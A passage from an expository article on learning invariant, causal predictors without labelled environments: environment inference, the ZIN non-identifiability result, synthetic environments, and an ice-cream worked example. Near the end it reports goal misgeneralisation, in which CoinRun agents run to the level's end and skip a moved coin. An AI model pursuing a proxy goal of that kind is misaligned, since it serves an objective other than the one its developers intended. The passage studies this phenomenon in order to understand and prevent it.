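That flexibility can cause large errors in environments unlike the training ones. On census data, with each state as an environment and income as the label, both adaptive methods improved on ordinary regression by less than 1%. But when the summary of each environment was a fixed list of averages and similar statistics, the flexible method's error nearly doubled. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The flexible method's error there was 24.11, against 0.89 for the method that only chooses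 features and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

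## Data without labelled environments, large pretrained models and trained agents

Methods such as invariant causal prediction and IRM need a record of the environment each example came from, which many data sets lack. Text collected from the web, for example, comes from a huge number of sources, and nobody has listed the conditions under which people wrote it. Some methods try to recover useful environments from the pooled data. Another approach is to make the data so varied that using a spurious feature would not reduce the training error that ERM minimizes.

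### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for the split of the data that makes an ordinary model appear as unstable as possible, then train a new model to be stable across that split. The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, for example with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed. Give each example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
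3. Train a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, using a method such as IRM or group DRO.

Suppose the reference model for the cow and camel photographs uses only the landscape. The second step then puts the photographs in which the landscape matches the animal into one environment and the exceptions into the other. Grass always means "cow" in the first environment and "camel" in the second, so the third step must drop the landscape. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a reference model that relies only on the spurious feature, this split violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible. The resulting environments differ much more sharply than the original Colored MNIST environments do.

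The table gives their test accuracies in per cent. The last column shows IRM on Colored MNIST and group DRO on the other two data sets, both using the true environments or groups.

| Data set | ERM | Inferred environments | Known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

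These are large improvements on ERM, but they don't show that the method works without any labels. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by its accuracy on the worst-performing group of a validation set, which requires group labels.

The method also depends heavily on the reference model. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST, ERM learned the digit's shape instead of the colour. The second step then separated the digits whose shape matched the label from those whose shape didn't, which made shape look unstable and colour look stable. ERM did well on this version, and the three-step method failed. With a hand-built reference model that used only colour, the method worked at every noise level, but building such a model requires knowing which feature is spurious.

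On Waterbirds, the method worked better with a reference model that was not fully trained. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks rely on easy features, such as background colour, early in training. Memorisation may be another reason, since a model that fits every example exactly has a penalty of zero under any split, which leaves the second step with nothing to maximise.

Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, also assume that the reference model, trained by ERM, has learned the spurious feature. They draw a subsample in which each class predicted by that model contains equal numbers of both labels. If the ERM model classifies every animal on grass as a cow, half the animals on grass in the subsample are camels. The landscape therefore no longer predicts the label, and a second model trained on the subsample has to use something else. If the ERM model had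 learned the animal's shape instead, the same procedure would make shape uninformative. Li and Xie propose a test of their assumption, but it needs some extra information about the environment.

### What pooled data cannot settle

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. Their example has two features, which we can call shape and colour, and a label. Each takes two values. They describe two processes that could have produced the data:

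- **Process A.** Shape causes the label and matches it 75% of the time in both environments. Colour is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
- **Process B.** Colour causes the label and matches it 85% of the time in both environments. Shape is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

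The table gives the percentage of examples of each kind. The pooled column assumes that both environments supply equal numbers of examples.

| Features that match the label | A, environment 1 | A, environment 2 | B, environment 1 | B, environment 2 | Pooled, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.0 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 63.75 |
| Shape only | 15.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Colour only | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 21.25 |
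| Neither | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The two processes give the same pooled data, so an algorithm that receives only pooled examples returns the same function in both cases, however many examples there are. A function that uses colour fails when colour changes under process A, and one that uses shape fails when shape changes under process B. If each example is marked with its environment, the choice is easy, because only one feature matches the label equally often in both environments.

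Lin and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any pooled distribution from several environments could also have been produced by another process with different invariant features.

They also built images for both processes. Process A is ordinary Colored MNIST, and process B is a version in which colour determines the label, apart from noise. In each test environment, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

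| Method | Environments given | Shape is the cause (A) | Colour is the cause (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Inferred environments (Creager's method) | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM using only the causal feature | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

ERM relies mostly on colour in both cases, and Creager's method relies mostly on shape in both, so each succeeds only where that feature is the right one to use. The good results of Creager's method on ordinary Colored MNIST therefore show that its assumption suits that data set, where ERM learns the wrong feature, but not that the method determined which feature was causal.

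### Using the time and place of each example

Photographs often come with a date or location even if nobody has sorted them into environments. Lin and colleagues use such side information, which they call Z, to infer the environments. They search for a function of Z that divides the examples to make the invariance penalty large, while training a predictor to keep it small.

They give two conditions on Z. First, once the invariant features are known, a split based on Z must never reveal anything more about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, some split based on Z must change that feature's relation to the label. Under some further assumptions, the method selects exactly the invariant features if both conditions hold. If either condition fails, it selects the wrong set.

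The first condition rules out splitting by the label itself, or by any direct cause or effect of it that is not among the features. If all the cows are in one environment and all the camels in the other, a blurred outline that could be either animal is always a cow in the first and a camel in the second, so even shape looks unstable. A simplified version of Creager's second step can produce this split. It groups photographs by the reference model's prediction, then puts the cows and camels of each group into different environments. If the cows on grass go into environment 1, the objective is the same whether the cows on sand go into environment 1 or 2. Putting them in environment 1 sorts the photographs by animal, while putting them in environment 2 sorts the photographs by whether the landscape matches the animal.

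Lin and colleagues trained models to predict house prices using houses built up to 1950, then tested them on later ones. With the year of construction as Z, their method had a mean squared error of 0.33 on the later houses, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with environments of about ten years each. They also tested the method on CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiling and gender was the spurious feature. Accuracy there depended heavily on the choice of Z. In the worst test environment, it was 47.6% with one other attribute of the face as Z, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using gender itself.

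For satellite data, using location as Z worked better than using climate (66.1% against 62.5% accuracy in a new region). Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict what grows in a place, which violates the first condition. Choosing Z well therefore requires some knowledge of how it relates to the label. This is less than a full list of environments, but it still has to come from outside the pooled inputs and labels.

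### Synthetic environments from one distribution

A recent proposal replaces this outside knowledge with an assumption about noise. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, assume that a numerical label follows

Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ is the causal function, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the causal prediction g₀(X). The causal function's squared error is then the same on average at every predicted value. If we give more weight to examples with low predictions, or to those with high ones, its risk does not change. Each such reweighting is a synthetic environment.

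Another function's errors may be larger at some predicted values than at others. For a simple example, let X₁ be −10 or 10 and let

Y = X₁ + ε

X₂ = Y + η

where ε and η are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other and of X₁. The causal rule predicts X₁ and always has a squared error of 1. ERM chooses ½X₁ + ½X₂, whose average squared error is only 0.5. When X₁ = 10, this rule predicts 9, 10 or 11. Its squared error is 0 at 9, 1 at 10 and 0 at 11. If we keep more of the examples with predictions of 10, ERM's risk rises and the causal rule's does not.

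Yang and colleagues show that it is enough to compare risks below each possible threshold s. With R(g) as the risk of g, their penalty is

T(g) = average over s of ( E[(Y − g(X))² · 1(g(X) ≤ s)] − R(g) · P(g(X) ≤ s) )²

where s follows the distribution of g's own predictions. They minimise R(g) + λT(g). The penalty is zero exactly when the average squared error is the same at every predicted value.

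Functions other than g₀ can also have zero penalty, so the method also assumes that the predictions of every zero-penalty function are uncorrelated with ε. This assumption fails if all the variables are jointly normal and the best linear predictor differs from the causal one. The best linear predictor then also has constant squared error, and its error is lower than the causal predictor's, so the method selects it for every λ. For example, given data from only one environment of the regression example with X₁ → Y → X₂, the method would choose the same rule as ERM and rely almost entirely on X₂.

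The proposal doesn't contradict Lin's theorem, because it excludes some of the possible processes by assumption, as LiNGAM does by assuming non-normal noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption cannot be tested with one distribution. The first can also be doubtful in practice. If a causal rule for house prices is typically wrong by 10%, its errors in money terms are much larger for expensive houses, and the proposal would penalize the rule for this.

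Their linear experiment satisfies both assumptions, with noise that clusters around two values. The label has one cause and one effect among the inputs. The table gives the mean squared error with λ = 10⁶.

| Change to the effect in the test | ERM | Penalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| Sign reversed | 9.17 | 4.03 |
| Noise tripled, link doubled | 8.93 | 4.02 |
| Sign reversed, link doubled | 13.86 | 4.01 |

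The penalised rule is almost exactly the causal one, even though the spurious feature lowers the loss in the data. The penalty therefore resolves a structural conflict without environment labels, though under ideal conditions. In a harder test, with a neural network and inputs that mixed cause and effect, the best penalties reduced the distance from the causal function from 0.70 to 0.41, but the largest penalty increased it to 0.80. The best λ also differed between test shifts, and the theory shows how λ should grow with the sample size but not which value to use.

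### Why more varied data may not help

People who train large models often hope that varied data will make environment labels unnecessary, because ERM may stop using spurious relations if the data contain enough exceptions to each one. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* (OOD means "out of distribution"), a comment on an online forum, quotes and disputes an argument against this hope. The argument adapts a remark in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* and uses an example about shorts and ice cream.

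Someone who wears shorts buys ice cream with a probability of 90% when the sun shines and 25% when it doesn't. The data record the shorts and the ice cream but not the weather. If s is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.65s

This probability depends on the local climate. Suppose people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. In a town where half of all days are sunny, s is 0.8 and the probability is 77%. In a town where a fifth of days are sunny, s is 0.5 and the probability is 57.5%. If we pool equal numbers of days from both towns, ERM learns a probability of about 69%, which is wrong in both towns.

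Data from more days in the same towns would not change this figure, and data from more towns would move it towards a new average, which would be right only for a town with the average value of s. Even adding data from the town where we want to use the model would not correct the figure, because ERM averages those data with the rest. If the data were labelled by town, we could estimate a separate probability for each town and see that the relation varies, but we still wouldn't know the right probability for a town without data.

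The error matters more if someone acts on the prediction. Assume that shorts have no effect on buying ice cream, so that the 90% and 25% apply to people in trousers too. In the first town, people buy ice cream on 77% of the days when they wear shorts and on 38% of other days. If everyone wore shorts every day, they would still buy ice cream on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 25% = 57.5% of days. An ice cream seller who gave away shorts, expecting sales to double, would therefore sell no more than before.

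The commenter objects that a deep network can discover hidden variables, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. One of the people who made the argument replies that a model trained on fixed data could propose such variables, but could not identify the right ones without environment labels or data from interventions.

The answer seems to depend on what else the data record. Suppose they include sunscreen, which people use on 95% of sunny days and 5% of others, whatever they wear. When people use sunscreen and wear shorts, the day is sunny 98.7% of the time in the first town and 95% in the second. The probability of buying ice cream is then 89% in the first town and 87% in the second, so the gap shrinks from 19.5 percentage points to about 2.4. This requires no interventions or town labels. More varied inputs for each example can therefore help even where more varied sources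 do not. But if nothing in the input reveals the weather, a larger network cannot recover it.

The argument faces several other objections:

- **The causal model may simply fit best.** A spurious rule needs many exceptions, so a large model that compresses its data well may end up with the true causes. This is plausible when the causes are in the input and the loss can approach zero. In the ice cream example, the missing weather keeps the loss well above zero.
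- **The training data may cover every situation that matters.** This is harder to believe for a system that people want to use for new tasks, or whose own actions change the conditions it works in.
- **Developers can keep training the model after release.** That may be enough for predictions in slowly changing conditions. But more ERM on new data may only replace one spurious relation with another, and it may come too late if conditions change suddenly.

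Fine-tuning might also correct what pretraining got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues succeeded by retraining only the last layer, which shows that this can work when the network already has the right features. It is less clear how much data a large general-purpose model would need.

### What language models add

Language models differ from the predictor in the ice cream example because their training text also discusses causes. A model can learn from an encyclopedia that hot weather increases ice cream sales. It could then give the right answer about free shorts without seeing the results of an experiment.

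Stating a causal relation is a different skill from inferring one from data. *Ice Cream Doesn’t Cause Drowning* introduces a benchmark for the second skill. It argues that existing tests are often too simple, because they ask models only to interpret causal relationships or to draw conclusions directly from raw data. Models may therefore miss problems such as selection bias or Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data.

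Neither skill guarantees that a classifier built on a language model will rely on causal features. A model might explain correctly why shorts don't cause ice cream sales, and a classifier fine-tuned from it might still use the word "shorts" to predict them. The detector of malicious prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie* did worse on a data set left out of its training, even though its base model was pretrained on a vast range of text. This is evidence that broad pretraining alone doesn't remove the problem. Testing whether broader pretraining reduces it would require comparing models that differ only in the variety of their training data.

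### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. Agents with different goals can earn the same reward in training, just as different functions can have the same loss.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, describes agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. They could still avoid the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but were using them for a goal other than collecting the coin, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

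The coin was at the end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" always earned the same reward, which left the goal underspecified. A program generated thousands of levels that differed in many other ways, but they counted as a single environment for telling these two goals apart.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin elsewhere in just a few per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. It helps to explain this that those levels make seeking the coin slightly more rewarding than running to the end. Suppose that 3% of levels have a moved coin, and that an agent running to the end happens to touch it in 40% of those. That agent succeeds on 98.2% of levels, while one that seeks the coin can succeed on all of them. An agent also cannot easily memorise the exceptions when there are many of them. But someone has to suspect that agents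 are relying on the coin's usual position before thinking to move it, just as someone has to suspect that a classifier is relying on the background before thinking to photograph cows on a beach.

An agent could instead learn several candidate goals and choose between them later, as DivDis does with classifiers. For example, it might learn one reward function based on the coin and another based on the end of the level, both of which fit the training levels. The two would then disagree on levels with the coin in a new place. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2023 that an agent built on a related idea could handle CoinRun's moved coins without new reward information.

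If a person chooses among eight candidate goals, three questions are enough, provided each question splits the remaining candidates in half. As with classifiers, though, the right goal has to be among the candidates, and the new levels have to separate them. These conditions are much harder to check for agents with more complicated goals.

### What an agent must know to adapt to many shifts

A theorem in Richens and Everitt's 2024 paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, seems to support the whole approach. It concerns an agent that makes a decision under many shifts, meaning interventions on the variables that affect the outcome. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. If its regret is low under a large enough set of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of those variables, which becomes exact as the regret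 goes to zero.

The proof shows how an observer could recover the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. For example, an ice cream seller decides each morning whether to prepare a portion for one customer. A sale earns 1, an unsold portion loses 1, and preparing nothing earns 0. On a cloudy day the customer buys with probability 25%, so preparing a portion earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average.

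Now tell the seller that a coin toss will decide the day. With probability m, someone will make sure that the customer buys. Otherwise, the day will be cloudy. Preparing a portion earns on average

m − 0.5(1 − m)

which is positive only if m is above one third. An optimal seller switches from "don't prepare" to "prepare" exactly there. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the customer's habits can slowly raise m, note where the seller switches, and work out that the probability of a sale on a cloudy day is 25%. A similar test gives the 90% for sunny days. If the observer then repeats the tests with the customer forced to wear shorts or trousers, the switching points stay the same, which reveals that clothing has no effect.

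The observer's estimate is less precise when the seller is not quite optimal. If the seller can lose up to 0.05 by switching too early or too late, the estimate of the 25% could be anywhere between 21% and 29%.

The theorem supports the idea behind selecting across environments, because it shows that an agent without a roughly correct causal model must do badly under at least one of the shifts it considers. But that set of shifts has to be very large, with interventions on all the variables that matter to the outcome and random mixtures of those interventions, like the seller's coin toss. Data from a few hospitals or countries include far fewer shifts. The theorem doesn't apply to the CoinRun agents because, although they did well on every training level, none of those levels included an intervention on the coin's position.

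The theorem also makes two assumptions that limit where it applies. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the outcome, just as the seller's preparation doesn't affect the weather. The second is that the best decision depends on the shift. If preparing a portion were always the better choice, the seller could have no regret without knowing anything about the customer.

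Low regret is also different from low loss for a single fixed function. In the theorem, the agent knows which shift it faces and can change its decisions accordingly. In the regression example, an agent that knew the relation between Y and X₂ had reversed would give X₂ a negative weight rather than ignore it, and would predict far better than the causal rule. An agent that adapts this well needs a causal model to work out what each shift does, but it can still use effects of the label, even unstable ones, to predict. The theorem is therefore more about what a robust agent must know than about which features it should use.
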